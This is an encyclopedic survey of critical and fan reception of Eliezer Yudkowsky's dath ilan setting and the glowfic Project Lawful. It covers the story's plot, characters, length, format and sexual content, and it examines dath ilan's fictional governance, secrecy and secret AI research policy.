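# Reception and critiques of Yudkowsky's dath ilan and Project Lawful

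## What dath ilan and Project Lawful are, and who has responded to them

Dath ilan is an imaginary civilization on a parallel Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who founded the discussion site LessWrong, invented it in 2014 and has kept adding to it since. Project Lawful, which readers also call planecrash, is the longest work based on dath ilan. Yudkowsky wrote the story, which is about 1.8 million words long, with a pseudonymous co-author, lintamande. In it, a young man from dath ilan dies in a plane crash and wakes in a fantasy country ruled by Hell.

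Dath ilan has roughly Earth's technology, a single world government, and people far better than ours at reasoning and working together. The Keepers, an order of highly trained reasoners, hold the knowledge they consider too dangerous for everyone else. The leadership's secrets include its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

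### From an April Fools' joke to a long story

Dath ilan began as a joke in "My April Fools Day Confession", a 2014 Tumblr post in which Yudkowsky claims to be an ordinary man from dath ilan who woke up in Yudkowsky's body. He says none of "his" ideas are original, because everybody in dath ilan learns them at school. The post already includes the secret about AI. The narrator remembers that nobody in dath ilan talked about advanced machine intelligence, and decides in hindsight that the people in charge must have wanted it that way.

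On April 1, 2021, Yudkowsky took questions on Facebook, again playing a visitor from dath ilan. Ben Pace copied most of the exchange to LessWrong, where it started a long argument about whether such a society could work.

Yudkowsky later "hugely revised" the setting around the premise that its median person is Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Alignment Forum's *Dath Ilan*, a wiki page on a sister site of LessWrong. An average person from dath ilan, if placed on Earth as a child, would grow up reading the standard academic theory of rational choice and then invent Yudkowsky's alternative to it. An older version of the page, Yudkowsky and Ravid's *Dath Ilan*, gives the average IQ as 143 in Earth terms.

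The hidden history also came after the first post. In the later stories, dath ilan has removed its past from public knowledge, locking away the old books and mothballing the old cities. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, a fan reference page, warns that details in the early posts may no longer hold. An objection to the society in the 2014 confession or the 2021 answers may therefore not apply to the one Keltham comes from, and two people arguing about "dath ilan" may mean different versions of it.

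Most of what readers know about the revised dath ilan comes from characters who have left it. Glowfic Wiki lists only one thread, "but hurting people is wrong", as even partly set there. In the others, a character stranded in another world describes dath ilan from memory, usually comparing it favorably with the new world.

Project Lawful began in 2021. When Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong in 2022, it had passed 1 million words and was still growing. The authors had finished it by December 2024. In the announcement, Yudkowsky told readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), his earlier and better-known fan fiction, that the new story had a less cautious hero than Harry, longer lectures and much unhealthier relationships.

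### The format and the authors

The story is a glowfic, a form of fiction in which two or more authors take turns writing forum posts, each speaking for their own characters. *What is a glowfic*, a guide for first-time readers, compares the format to an ordinary comment thread. The reader starts with the top post and works down through the replies. Each reply usually has a picture of the character who is speaking or thinking, which changes with the character's mood. Occasionally a reply has no words, only a picture showing the character's facial expression.

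In one late scene, for example, Keltham and the wizard Carissa Sevar, both with magically enhanced intelligence, cast mind-reading spells on each other in a sealed room. One post sets out her thoughts, a later one sets out his, and she reacts to what she has just seen in his mind. Very little else happens, and the two authors use the scene to show each other and their readers how their characters reason.

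Yudkowsky, under the pen name Iarwain, wrote Keltham and everything about dath ilan. Lintamande wrote Carissa, most of the rest of the cast and most of the world around them. Other writers took smaller parts. For example, apprenticebard played Korva, who late in the story lists for Keltham every mistake he has made. The story is set in Golarion, the world of the tabletop role-playing game Pathfinder, in a version that lintamande and friends had made more consistent and used in many earlier stories. Judgments of the story therefore apply to the work of at least two writers, and critics who take it as a statement of Yudkowsky's philosophy are mostly talking about Keltham's half.

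Project Lawful is divided into threads, which work like the volumes of a series, but the threads have no chapters. Fans have supplied some chapter divisions. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* includes a table of contents that volunteers made for a read-along podcast, with word counts for the opening. The first three of its "books" total about 91,000 words, which is the length of a full novel and about a twentieth of the whole work.

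### The plot, including the ending

Keltham is selfish by dath ilan's standards and a little brighter than its average. He wants to get rich, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children to prove to his civilization that it undervalues people like him. After the crash, he wakes near the front line of a war against demons. Carissa, who serves there with the army of Cheliax, reports him to her government.

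Cheliax worships Asmodeus, the god of Hell. Its rulers immediately see how valuable Keltham's science, mathematics and economics could be, and they set up a research project with him at the center and Carissa as his guide. They also hide from him what kind of country he is in. Cheliax is officially classed as Evil in Golarion, but Keltham does not know what the word means there. His upbringing makes him easier to fool, because he grew up without any record of real tyrannies to compare Cheliax with. Yudkowsky and Ravid point out that the hidden history leaves characters from dath ilan with almost no idea of what a badly coordinated society looks like.

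While he lectures on logic and probability and works out how to make sulfuric acid by magic, his hosts try to corrupt him, hoping he will side with them when he finds out the truth. According to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, a fan wiki entry, he has occasional suspicions and tests them half-heartedly. He learns the truth only at the end of the sixth thread. A large share of Golarion's dead go to Hell, which tortures them, often for centuries, before turning them into devils.

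Keltham decides that he would rather destroy all of creation than let this go on. The rest of the plot depends on how the gods of Golarion bargain. They all follow a version of Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, under which giving in to threats is a mistake because it invites more of them, so nobody can extort the gods by threatening to end the world. But some gods already have the power to end it, and the existing order is a compromise under which each of those gods prefers that the world continue. If a newcomer acquires the same power and truly prefers destruction to the way things are, the gods, who can check whether that preference is real, have a reason to offer better terms.

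This constrains the characters in odd ways. Nethys, the god of knowledge, has watched other versions of these events and wants Keltham to win, but doesn't dare remove any obstacle from his path. If Keltham succeeded only through that help, the other gods would see his demands as a threat by Nethys and refuse to negotiate. Keltham also refuses to dull his horror at the prospect of killing everyone he has met, because Pharasma, the goddess who created their universe, might take that as a sign that he was preparing to extort her.

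Carissa opposes the plan. She thinks ceasing to exist is far worse than going to Hell, so she considers even a small chance of total destruction a catastrophe. When magic raises her intelligence as far as it will go, she first looks for a safer way to overthrow Hell but does not find one.

Keltham uses antimatter to blast his way to the Starstone, an object that can turn mortals into gods. One friendly god dies holding off the others while Keltham, Carissa and a third character, Pilar, use it. Keltham then tells the gods what he will do if talks fail, and they settle. Hell shuts down, the gods stop holding back mortal technology, and ordinary life improves in a few inexpensive ways. Keltham puts himself into long-term stasis to see whether the world will feel less alien to him later. Readers still argue about whether his position differs from a plain threat.

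### Where the responses are

Most of the public response is on LessWrong, with some on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do good. Thomas Kwa's "How dath ilan coordinates around solving alignment" appeared on both sites and collects the passages relevant to secret AI research. Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement of Project Lawful received more than a hundred comments.

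Few people write full posts about dath ilan. The page kept by Yudkowsky and Ravid links to 23 such posts and displays 15 of them first. Of those 15, David Udell wrote six, Kwa wrote two, and Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote four, so agreement among posts on this list is weak evidence that readers agree.

The best-known response is "Review: Planecrash", which the blogger L Rudolf L published on LessWrong in December 2024. It gives two reasons to read the story: the characters are unusually good at their jobs, and the story contains the clearest account anywhere of Yudkowsky's philosophy as one connected system. L Rudolf L admires that system but doubts that it is as rigorous as it is made out to be. The longest part of the review is about how dath ilan governs itself, and the review covers little of the plot beyond the opening situation. L Rudolf L later wrote that the philosophy had been the real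 subject.

LessWrong's moderators then "curated" the essay, which put it at the top of the front page for about a week and sent it by email to about 30,000 people. The moderators estimate that half of the recipients usually open such an email, so perhaps 15,000 people opened this one. For many of them, the essay must have been the first full description of Project Lawful they had seen. Some went on to read the story itself, including one commenter who had given up on it years before, tried again because of the essay, and reported finishing it about six weeks later.

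The 2025 review contest at Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that shares many readers with LessWrong, drew an entry on the subject. Personal blogs took it up in 2026. Fans maintain the wiki pages, e-book versions and an audio edition. Some readers are hostile, notably on awful.systems, a forum whose members make fun of LessWrong and related communities. One thread there quotes Yudkowsky's warning about the story's sexual content and includes this advice for newcomers: "start here. or don't, of course." Someone could write this kind of mockery after reading only the announcement, so it is poor evidence about the other 1.8 million words.

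No large news outlet appears to have reviewed the story. Nearly everyone who has commented on it publicly, friendly or hostile, had an opinion about Yudkowsky before reading it.

### What this record cannot show

Nobody has surveyed the readers of Project Lawful. Most people who tried a few pages and left said nothing about it, so the comment threads can't show what share of readers finished the story or liked what they read. Counting favorable and unfavorable comments doesn't help, because people who finish a story this long are more likely to have enjoyed it.

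Even the formal assessments come from people who had read only part of Project Lawful. LessWrong users vote each year on the best posts of an earlier year, and the story's 2022 announcement was a candidate. One voter gave it +9 after reading most of the first book. Another gave it −1 after reading perhaps 15 percent without getting hooked. That vote was partly a judgment of the announcement itself, which contains none of the story's ideas.

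Public discussion is also limited because people avoid spoilers. Yudkowsky asked people not to post them in the comments on the announcement, and he and Ravid leave at least one related story off their main list for the same reason. Some of the most detailed discussion, including Yudkowsky's answers to readers' questions, takes place on an invitation-only chat server. As a result, critics have publicly written far more about the opening than about the bargain with the gods, although the bargain is the hardest test of the story's ideas about threats.

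## The story as read: characters, length, format and sexual content

People who like Project Lawful usually like its characters, mostly for being good at their jobs. L Rudolf L calls the story "competence porn". Hardly anyone in it does something stupid because the plot requires it. The characters think hard about what they want, capable opponents think hard about how to stop them, and the smarter side tends to win. L Rudolf L says it sometimes felt like reading a good team's meeting notes on a difficult problem, and thinks a certain type of person will find this relaxing, even with Hell in the background.

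The authors treat the villains the same way. Abrogail, the queen of Cheliax, enjoys torture but spends much of her time annoyed at how incompetent everyone around her is. Her high priestess, Aspexia Rugatonn, is annoyed that people don't know how to be useful within the limits of Asmodeus's instructions. Another reader on LessWrong praised the story for showing how people with a strange and evil ideology could be sane and have a consistent worldview.

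One commenter thinks L Rudolf L gives Cheliax too much credit, because readers see the country on its best behavior. Its two most powerful people spend a ridiculous amount of time on Keltham's project, and its success depends on Keltham, whom they can't force to help. The project falls apart almost as soon as he and Carissa are both gone. If the commenter is right, the plot explains why Cheliax seems so competent, which is better writing than simply making everyone clever.

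The long deception of Keltham is the best example of this kind of thinking. An unsigned entry in *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest Vol 2* (2025), a collection of Astral Codex Ten contest entries, describes it in detail. The reviewer calls Project Lawful a remake of *The Truman Show* in which both sides are competent. In the original film, a man doesn't know that his whole life is a television program.

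Keltham looks for things that would be more likely if his hosts were lying than if they were honest. For example, they keep him in an isolated fortress. They have a good excuse, because a god tried to kidnap him the last time he went out, but a conspiracy would also want him there, so it still counts slightly against them. He also runs tests that would be hard for liars to pass. He demands many books with odd characteristics, which an honest government could fetch from a big library but a dishonest one would have to forge in a hurry.

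On the conspirators' side, a student called Asmodia uses a wall to track what they must not let slip. Guards drag anyone who makes a mistake to the wall, where she explains in capital letters how many bits of evidence they have leaked. A clue worth one bit is twice as likely if there is a conspiracy as if there isn't, so it doubles the odds of one. The TV Tropes entry describes Keltham's tests as half-hearted. The contest reviewer was more impressed, and thought any errors in this part were too obscure to spoil it.

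L Rudolf L's favorite character is Carissa, who is so driven that she accidentally becomes a cleric of the god of self-improvement. L Rudolf L calls her story perhaps "the greatest arc of grit and unfolding ambition" in any fiction they have read. After Keltham leaves, she realizes how wrong she was to work for Hell, erases her memory of realizing it, and sells her soul to an archdevil in exchange for magic and the rights to certain souls. The contest reviewer considers her descent into Hell to save Keltham's lost students one of the best parts of the work. Yudkowsky's co-author, Lintamande, wrote Carissa, so much of the warmest praise for Project Lawful is praise for Lintamande. A LessWrong commenter, however, found Carissa a bit too evil and preferred the gods, especially when they talked to each other.

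Opinions of Keltham are more mixed. L Rudolf L places him "somewhere between annoying and endearing". Keltham thinks in concepts that the local language has no short words for, and he keeps wondering how its speakers manage to talk when "probability distribution" takes so many syllables. This is typical of the story's humor, which another reader called top notch. On awful.systems, blakestacey quoted L Rudolf L's praise of Yudkowsky's intelligent characters and joked that "intelligent" here means "insufferable". Despite that praise, L Rudolf L also complains that Keltham's wordiness gets in the way of everything else.

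A Goodreads reviewer calls it "a rare treat" that the story makes sense, but is strongly ambivalent about several parts of it. The most positive account comes from the commenter who went back to Project Lawful because of L Rudolf L's essay. They spent around three hours a day on it for about a month and a half, said that it "kind of ate my life", and think it is probably a great work of literature. They wouldn't have wanted it shorter, except for a couple of chapters that could be cut as easily as Tom Bombadil from *The Lord of the Rings*.

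### The length

Reading 1.8 million words at 250 words a minute takes 120 hours. This estimate is realistic, since the six-week reader's schedule comes to about 135 hours. Listening takes longer: one person estimated the 195-episode audio edition at roughly 150 hours, but a narrator reading the full text at 150 words a minute would need 200.

The most detailed complaint comes from a podcaster who had spent 16 months on a read-through of *Worth the Candle*, a 1.6-million-word web serial. The podcaster tried to do the same for Project Lawful but stopped after 200,000 words, the length of two novels. In the podcaster's view, that stretch contained one major plot point and the setup for the next, which would normally take about 25,000 words. The podcaster called this an order-of-magnitude difference, although the figures give a ratio of eight to one.

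The podcaster obviously doesn't mind long books, and found the mathematics and decision theory interesting, but objects that too little happens and the characters develop too slowly. This is one person's impression of the first ninth of the work, which ends well before most of the events that admirers mention. But if the same ratio held to the end, Project Lawful would contain about 225,000 words' worth of action, roughly two novels' worth in a work as long as eighteen.

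Whether that is a fault depends on how much readers enjoy the many pages of characters thinking. One admirer lists those pages among the story's strengths, but says anyone who doesn't enjoy them could cut most of the text and lose nothing. Another reader gave up on Project Lawful, though not because of its format, since they went on to read a lot of other glowfic and now generally prefer the form to regular books. Their best guesses are that Project Lawful isn't dense enough and that they didn't like its characters enough to spend so much time with them.

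Several readers who like the story wish it were shorter. One would prefer a version half or a third as long. Another, who calls it one of the best and one of the worst books they have ever read, thinks a smart editor could cut it to a third of its length and lose almost nothing of value. A third of Project Lawful would be 600,000 words, almost as long as HPMOR, which has 660,000.

The reader who suggested a half or a third also noted that fans may not agree about which parts to cut. The comments suggest that they don't, and that cuts made for one group would remove parts another group wants. Some found the lectures too long. L Rudolf L, who admits to skimming, picks out a rant about statistics and a few pages of Yudkowsky's thinly disguised Twitter feuds. Some people want little except the passages about dath ilan, and Thomas Kwa has proposed extracting the story's lessons.

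### The format

The podcaster blames the length on glowfic, because its authors write mainly for their own enjoyment and nothing forces them to be brief. In the same comment, the podcaster concedes that the format lets an author produce hundreds of thousands of words without effort. That ease is also the best defense of the format, because without the forum game Yudkowsky probably wouldn't have written a tightly edited 600,000-word novel instead, and might have written nothing of the kind. This explains why the first draft is so long, but not why nobody has edited it since.

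The authors also made up part of the world as they went along. In the comments on *ProjectLawful.com*, Yudkowsky's 2022 announcement, a reader asked whether the co-authors planned the story elsewhere or created it in the posts themselves. Someone replied that both authors had brought a lot of existing worldbuilding but added more as the story needed it. Yudkowsky sometimes asked people on Twitter for the best way to do something and used the answers as inspiration for dath ilan.

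Many readers found the format easy to get used to. One saw only one real drawback, which was that without chapters, the places to stop for the night are sometimes far apart. The same reader had to change the site's styling to make the text comfortable to read. The six-week reader gave up on the story the first time and later blamed the original presentation. A fan-made e-book worked for this reader once it was unpacked into separate web pages and read in a browser with the character pictures left in. This reader thinks the pictures matter a great deal to the feel of the story. Someone else says you can skip them without missing much.

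The e-books and the audio edition help people who can't stand reading a forum, but they don't address the podcaster's complaint, which is about what happens in the story.

The game rules put off some readers too. Characters in Golarion have "spell slots", which limit how many spells a wizard can prepare, and talk about these as facts of nature. One fan found this jarring at first but came to think that clear rules made for puzzles a reader could solve. Another reader, also enjoying the story, advised someone not to learn more about the Pathfinder rules in case it spoiled their enjoyment.

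### The contest entry's verdict

The contest reviewer read all of Project Lawful and considered it four stories in one: a game of Dungeons & Dragons, the *Truman Show* remake, a math textbook and a love story.

The reviewer thinks the game works. Keltham starts out powerless and ends up as arguably the most powerful being in the universe, the world holds together, and the authors handle Nethys's secret interventions very well. The reviewer's main complaint is that lintamande writes less and less as the story goes on. Early on, her strengths make up for Yudkowsky's main weakness, that his characters tend to sound alike, but the problem grows as he writes more of the text. His characters all express annoyance in the same theatrical way, which the reviewer finds funny once or twice and then tiresome.

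The reviewer thinks the deception plot is the best executed of the four and regrets only that the authors drop it after Keltham escapes.

The reviewer recommends the lectures highly, and doubts that readers will easily find better intuitive explanations of formal logic or of the dispute between the two main schools of statistics. (A LessWrong reader was cooler, and called the math classes neither the best possible explanations nor the worst.) On decision theory, the reviewer speaks as an interested layman who finds Yudkowsky's views convincing but sees a cost in them. The cost shows up in how three characters rank the possible fates of the world:

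| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keltham | improved | destroyed | left as it is |
| Carissa | improved | left as it is | destroyed |
| Pharasma | left as it is | improved | destroyed |

All three would rather see the world improved than destroyed. But the gods ignore mere threats, so Pharasma will bargain only with someone who ranks the outcomes as Keltham does.

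Keltham and Carissa both prefer an improved world to the present one, but only Keltham has the leverage to get it, because he would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is. The reviewer points out that letting this third option affect the outcome, when nobody ends up choosing it, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a group's choice between two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Violating the condition gives people a reason to tamper with their own preferences. Carissa, for example, would gain Keltham's bargaining power if she could make herself truly prefer destruction to the present world. The reviewer still prefers this to the uncoordinated result, in which Keltham destroys the world although everyone would rather have improved it. The reviewer plans to use Yudkowsky's other ideas alongside existing ones and "not follow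 them off any cliffs".

The reviewer enjoyed the love story but doesn't expect it to "echo through the ages", and admits to reading few romance novels. The last two threads, which come after Keltham and Carissa read each other's minds, struck the reviewer as closer to a summary than a narrative, and less fun to read. The reviewer excuses this, arguing that the plot had become too complicated for the authors to finish every part of it properly. They finished the main story and dropped the rest, rather than abandoning it all or working on it for the rest of their lives, as Tolkien did with his mythology.

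The reviewer loved Project Lawful but doesn't know how much an average person would enjoy it. The reviewer thinks the layout makes it more approachable than a book, while the length, math, obscure references, sex and philosophy make it less so. The reviewer also thinks anyone who finishes the review should at least try the story.

### The sexual content

Keltham and Carissa have their first date less than a day after he arrives. They develop a BDSM relationship in which Keltham is the dominant partner, and the story contains explicit scenes. According to the contest reviewer, those scenes are in short, separate threads with summaries, so readers can skip them and still follow the plot.

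The plot depends on Keltham's relationship with Carissa, so readers can't skip it. His hosts in Cheliax encourage it as a trap. They hope he will act on desires that dath ilan keeps its people from learning about, do evil things as a result, and damn himself. The two develop real feelings for each other, and he is devastated when he discovers that she has been deceiving him. Near the end, he has to decide whether he can trust her not to sabotage his plan once they are both gods.

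Some readers, including the contest reviewer, like the sexual content, and L Rudolf L admits to a mild crush on Carissa. Some fans who list the sex among the story's drawbacks complain that it isn't sexy. One says the scenes are about moral dilemmas and deception, and another says they are mostly talking.

Others like the story but are careful about whom they recommend it to. One reader who loved it said that few people want "medium-core S&M" and "hardcore decision theory" in the same book. That comment is about the audience and implies no moral objection to the scenes.

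A critic could object to how the story treats consent. Keltham agrees to the relationship without knowing that a government is using it against him, and Carissa serves rulers who torture people for disobedience. But there seems to be no detailed public critique of this kind. The closest thing on awful.systems is blakestacey's remark about "an abusive relationship disguised as kink", which is about *Fifty Shades of Grey*, a book L Rudolf L had named as one of the ingredients of Project Lawful. In the same remark, blakestacey says that such a relationship would be a great premise for an erotic thriller if the author knew what she was writing. Yudkowsky and lintamande do know what they are writing, since the plot centers on the deception and Yudkowsky warned readers in advance about the unhealthy relationships.

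The most substantial objection in that thread comes from a user called YourNetworkIsHaunted, who dislikes the search for a single rule of rational choice that would suit any values in any situation. The user argues that removing the context from a decision makes it easy to hide the assumptions behind a repugnant conclusion.

Outsiders have also used Yudkowsky's fiction to discredit his views on AI, but they mostly cite his Harry Potter fan fiction, HPMOR, rather than Project Lawful. The newsletter writer SE Gyges, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), argues that people from the AI safety movement shouldn't make policy and describes its founder as "a fan fiction author". Gyges names HPMOR in an earlier thread, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult* (2026). The software engineer Ian Duncan, in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), mentions a Harry Potter story that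 served as "a recruiting pipeline". The sex in these titles refers to the conduct of real people, not to scenes in Project Lawful.

Duncan's literary criticism is about HPMOR too. In Huxiu's abridged Chinese translation, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), Duncan objects to Harry's idea that he is responsible for any disaster he could have prevented. Hermione replies that this leaves other people almost no agency, and Duncan thinks the story never gives her a satisfactory answer. The same objection would also apply to Keltham, who decides alone to risk everyone's existence.

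The sexual content of a story has no bearing on whether its author is right about AI. People can examine the premises and reasoning behind Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI could kill everyone without knowing what else he has written. Duncan's follow-up essay, *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), has a section headed "A reference check is not an ad hominem", which is fair up to a point. When people ask the public to trust their judgment, their record matters, including their past predictions and conflicts of interest, but a relationship between two fictional characters isn't part of that record.

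The sexual content affects who reads the story's philosophy. L Rudolf L complains that Yudkowsky left the best description of his philosophy scattered across an R-rated fan fiction on an obscure forum. Many of the people best placed to find mistakes in that philosophy will never read it. Yudkowsky has joked about one of them, the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, refusing to read it.

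## Dath ilan as a society: its institutions, secrecy and plausibility

L Rudolf L admits that dath ilan's system of government doesn't matter to the plot. Most of the detail comes from a long passage in Project Lawful about how Keltham learned the system as a child. Teachers ask children to imagine that Civilization, dath ilan's name for its worldwide society, doesn't exist yet. The children then work out what people who understood cooperation would build.

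Dath ilan's institutions begin with property, which is only an agreement to act as if each field had a tag with somebody's name on it. Young Keltham thinks that people own whatever they get by fair trade. An adult asks him to suppose that one woman, Elzbeth, has acquired all the land in the world through fair trades, and asks why children born afterwards should go along with the tags. Keltham eventually gives in. Dath ilan solves this problem by having people pay rent for land and giving everyone a share of the rent from birth.

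Keltham immediately demands his share in cash. He learns that the government spends all of it on services such as supervising the police, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and running Quiet Cities for the 5 percent of people who can't be happy in ordinary society. He asks to see the accounts, gets a children's edition with pictures, and reads 22 pages before running off to play. The exercise gives every citizen a standard for judging the government, which they should replace if it does worse than what they could build from scratch.

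### Elections, rules and rehearsed revolts

According to the same passage, cities in dath ilan have tried voting on everything directly and electing leaders. Both methods work for fifty people but fail for ten thousand, because voters don't have time to study every issue or to judge strangers. Dath ilan therefore passes votes up through several levels, each small enough for people to talk to the person who holds their vote.

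| Level | Votes each person holds |
|---|---|
| Delegate | at least 50; above 200, extra votes count for less |
| Elector | 4,000 to 25,000 |
| Representative | 300,000 to 3,000,000 |
| Legislator | the nine candidates with the most votes from Representatives |

Voters list three choices for Delegate. They can drop a politician from the list immediately but must wait 60 days to add one, so a charismatic newcomer can't take over quickly. Nobody can move up to the next level. Delegates can never become Electors, for example, so Electors can't use promotion to reward obedience.

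The nine Legislators mostly maintain existing rules. For each rule, one Legislator must read it aloud and take personal responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another must do the same or the rule lapses. The rest of the government also makes one named person responsible for each decision, because Keltham's people think committees let everyone escape blame.

Everyone in dath ilan can vote from the age of thirteen, and younger children can vote if they pass the competence tests. Once voters have settled what they want, officials rely heavily on prediction markets to choose policies that would achieve it. People bet on what a policy would do, and the price serves as a forecast. This reliance on markets is the most technocratic part of the design, and few sane people in dath ilan would question a market's forecast much, even in private.

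Once a year, everyone in dath ilan rehearses overthrowing the government. In some years they have to defeat a pretend corrupt army. In others, the army refuses to fire on civilians, and people have to set up a working government by the end of the day without trusting the existing politicians or the computer network. The rehearsals lower the cost of a real revolt, which limits how badly the government can treat people before they rebel. They also show that a revolt would cost about 5 percent of a year's output. Including the rehearsals, dath ilan spends more on making sure its people could defeat the army than on the army itself.

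The Keepers are a further check on the government. The head of the army has a Keeper who can stop the government from firing him, demoting him or cutting his pay, so he can refuse politicians' orders to crush resistance without losing his job.

L Rudolf L finds all this very coherent and thinks Yudkowsky is underrated as a political thinker. He thinks few writers see incentives and economics so clearly, and fewer combine that with Yudkowsky's concern for people. The praise is understandable because most of the rules come with a specific failure they are supposed to prevent, which is more than most fictional utopias offer. However, nobody has tried the whole design.

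### The secret AI policy

The secret policy began a few generations before the stories take place. The highest Keeper met the nine Legislators in secret, and they soon called an emergency closed assembly of the 324 Representatives. (Keltham puts the number at about a thousand, so either it grew or the authors changed it.) She told the Representatives that the universe was more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization had to shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

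She asked that Civilization slow or stop work on several major technologies and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing before. She also asked that about a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, appear to burn out or retire while actually joining a secret project under maximum security. She could in principle explain why, but doing so then would add to the danger because nothing was in place to stop the information from spreading.

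Ordinary people see only traces of this. The narrator of the 2014 confession remembers that computers stopped improving about ten years before he left, and feels sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips. In Project Lawful, the Keepers bet against a plan to teach children more computer science, explaining only that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. Keltham eventually finds it odd that he has never come across ordinary speculation about vastly powerful minds, since plenty of people should have thought of it. By then the setting also includes the hidden history, and he wonders whether its purpose is to conceal gods.

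### Whether people can consent to secrets

Dath ilan's voters elected the Representatives who met in the closed assembly, but never learned what the highest Keeper had asked for. They therefore couldn't oppose the policy or remove the politicians who approved it.

A defender could answer that people can agree to a rule about secrets without knowing the secrets, as voters in real democracies do when they fund intelligence agencies. Dath ilan's people know that the Keepers exist and that they hold dangerous knowledge. Parts of the AI work were also open to outside checking. The narrator of the 2014 confession suspects that the authorities deliberately publicized the decision theory the developers were using so that as many people as possible could check it for mistakes.

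This answers part of the objection, but people who have agreed to the rule also need some way to tell whether the Keepers are still using it well. One character in Project Lawful more or less concedes that they have none. The Keepers have sometimes bet against proposals for reasons nobody else could work out, and "what the Keepers bid against, largely doesn't get done". The character sees no sign of a plot to rule the world, but admits that if the Keepers were corrupt, they could be steering Civilization this way.

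The markets don't solve this. A bad forecaster normally loses money, but bets on a policy's effects usually pay out only if someone adopts the policy. When the Keepers' bets lead to a proposal being rejected, nobody finds out whether the Keepers were right. The yearly rehearsals don't help much either, because they train people to fight a government that is visibly oppressing them.

The Keepers also break dath ilan's own rule about power. Keltham advises giving a power you don't trust to one person, logging every use of it, and having somebody review the log, but nobody outside the order can review the Keepers' reasons. The narration in Project Lawful jokes that the Keeper attached to the head of the army might secretly control him by talking to him, a skill the Keepers are supposed to have. It then says that a corrupt order would use a hidden Keeper for that, so removing the official one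 would achieve nothing. That is probably true, but it means that no arrangement of offices protects the public from the Keepers, and that the public's safety depends on the Keepers being as honest as people think.

Dath ilan also withholds information from people about themselves. It pays them to have children according to how much it wants more people like them. Voters choose which traits to favor, so this selective breeding is public policy. But according to a passage that TV Tropes quotes from the story, Civilization would have told Keltham his own subsidy only when he reached 20. He assumes he would get nothing, so he plans to have 144 children, and he dies without finding out that Civilization would have paid him. His selfishness counted against him, but he is happier and more driven than average, and Civilization would have wanted at least four children from him "out of sheer curiosity".

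Dath ilan also treats the idea of BDSM as an infohazard. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias*, a fan guide to worlds of this kind, attributes this to an extreme imbalance between the numbers of sadists and masochists. Presumably many people who learned of BDSM would discover a desire they had little chance of satisfying. (In the earliest stories, people in dath ilan had simply never heard of it.) Secrecy may well spare some of them unhappiness, but it takes away their choice about whether to know, and it leaves someone from dath ilan who ends up elsewhere badly prepared, as Keltham is in Cheliax.

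### "dark ilan" and the size of the hidden history

A reader could accept that dath ilan needs to hide its AI work but doubt that it needs to hide all of history. Ozy Brennan makes this case in *dark ilan*, an affectionate fan-fiction parody full of dath ilan's slang and ways of thinking.

The hero, Vellam, is a former cheese inspector of exactly average intelligence who compensates by working up to a hundred hours a week. He figured out the secret about AI by himself and now lives in the hidden laboratory where the research takes place. There he tells a Keeper that hiding history makes no sense.

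The Keeper replies that hiding history prevents people from starting their own research into the dangers. Vellam points out that dath ilan already has self-driving cars and programs that trade in prediction markets, which are much better clues that a thinking machine is possible than knowing whether fire came before farming. The Keeper then says the dangerous fact is how fast computers improve, which history would reveal. Vellam answers that the faster computers developed, the less history you would need to hide, so a century or two before the first computer should be enough. When the Keeper brings up engineered pandemics and nanotechnology, Vellam asks whether those appeared at the same time as writing.

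Keepers may mislead but never lie, and Vellam notices that the Keeper hasn't said he is wrong. The real reason for hiding history is that the universe is full of alien superintelligences with goals unlike ours. People made deals with them throughout history, and one of them ran a country for two hundred years, so the whole record had to be hidden. Cats are also intelligent and have asked the Keepers not to tell anyone. The Keeper then recruits Vellam to study magic.

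Brennan's joke works because a secret this big needs an equally big explanation. Vellam's argument also holds up well outside the parody. If the aim is to hide the speed of computing, a better reason for secrecy shortens the period that needs hiding.

The best argument for hiding all of history is that a partial gap would hint at which period matters. If the record stopped two centuries before the first computer, curious people would ask what happened then, and some would guess. A long record might also show technology speeding up over thousands of years, which could lead a reader to expect the same of computers. These are reasons for hiding more than two centuries, but they hardly justify the loss, which includes everything people could have learned from real tyrannies and mistakes.

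In the setting, AI isn't necessarily the only reason dath ilan hid its history. Glowfic Wiki says only that dath ilan did so at great expense and keeps the reasons secret, and the highest Keeper spoke of several technologies. So Vellam's argument is strong against AI as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out a reason that Yudkowsky hasn't revealed, though readers have no way to assess one.

Vellam also complains that nobody has ever shown him an infohazard. He says that since dath ilan trains everyone to avoid them, there should be a small, fairly harmless one for teaching. The Keeper says there is one, and it is AI. The punchline is funny, but the complaint also applies to the original dath ilan, where the public has to take the danger on trust.

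### The agreed date for a revolt

Keltham says that if a tyranny took hold in dath ilan, everyone would wait for an obvious date, such as a solar eclipse or the end of the year, and rise up together. They wouldn't need to send messages, because each person could guess which date the others would pick. A commenter on L Rudolf L's review asked why the government wouldn't also know the date and prepare for it. Dath ilan could keep its army too weak to resist the population, but the commenter thought this came close to assuming the problem away.

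Someone replied that most oppressive governments in history have been unable to handle a popular uprising, and that the army often joins in, as it did in Russia in February 1917. In dath ilan, soldiers who changed sides could also count on the rebels to pay them at least as well as the regime did, as long as the revolt needed them.

The Russian example supports the reply up to a point. The protests in Petrograd grew out of strikes on International Women's Day, a date the police also knew. Troops fired on the crowds a few days later. The next day whole regiments mutinied, and within a week the tsar had abdicated. Knowing the date in advance didn't help the government, because it had no force to use once enough soldiers refused to shoot.

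But the same tsar had survived the revolution of 1905, when there were huge strikes and some mutinies but the army largely stayed loyal, so "most" is too strong. The crowds of 1917 also didn't coordinate in Keltham's way. They were hungry, the country was losing a war, and the garrison was full of conscripts who didn't want to go to the front.

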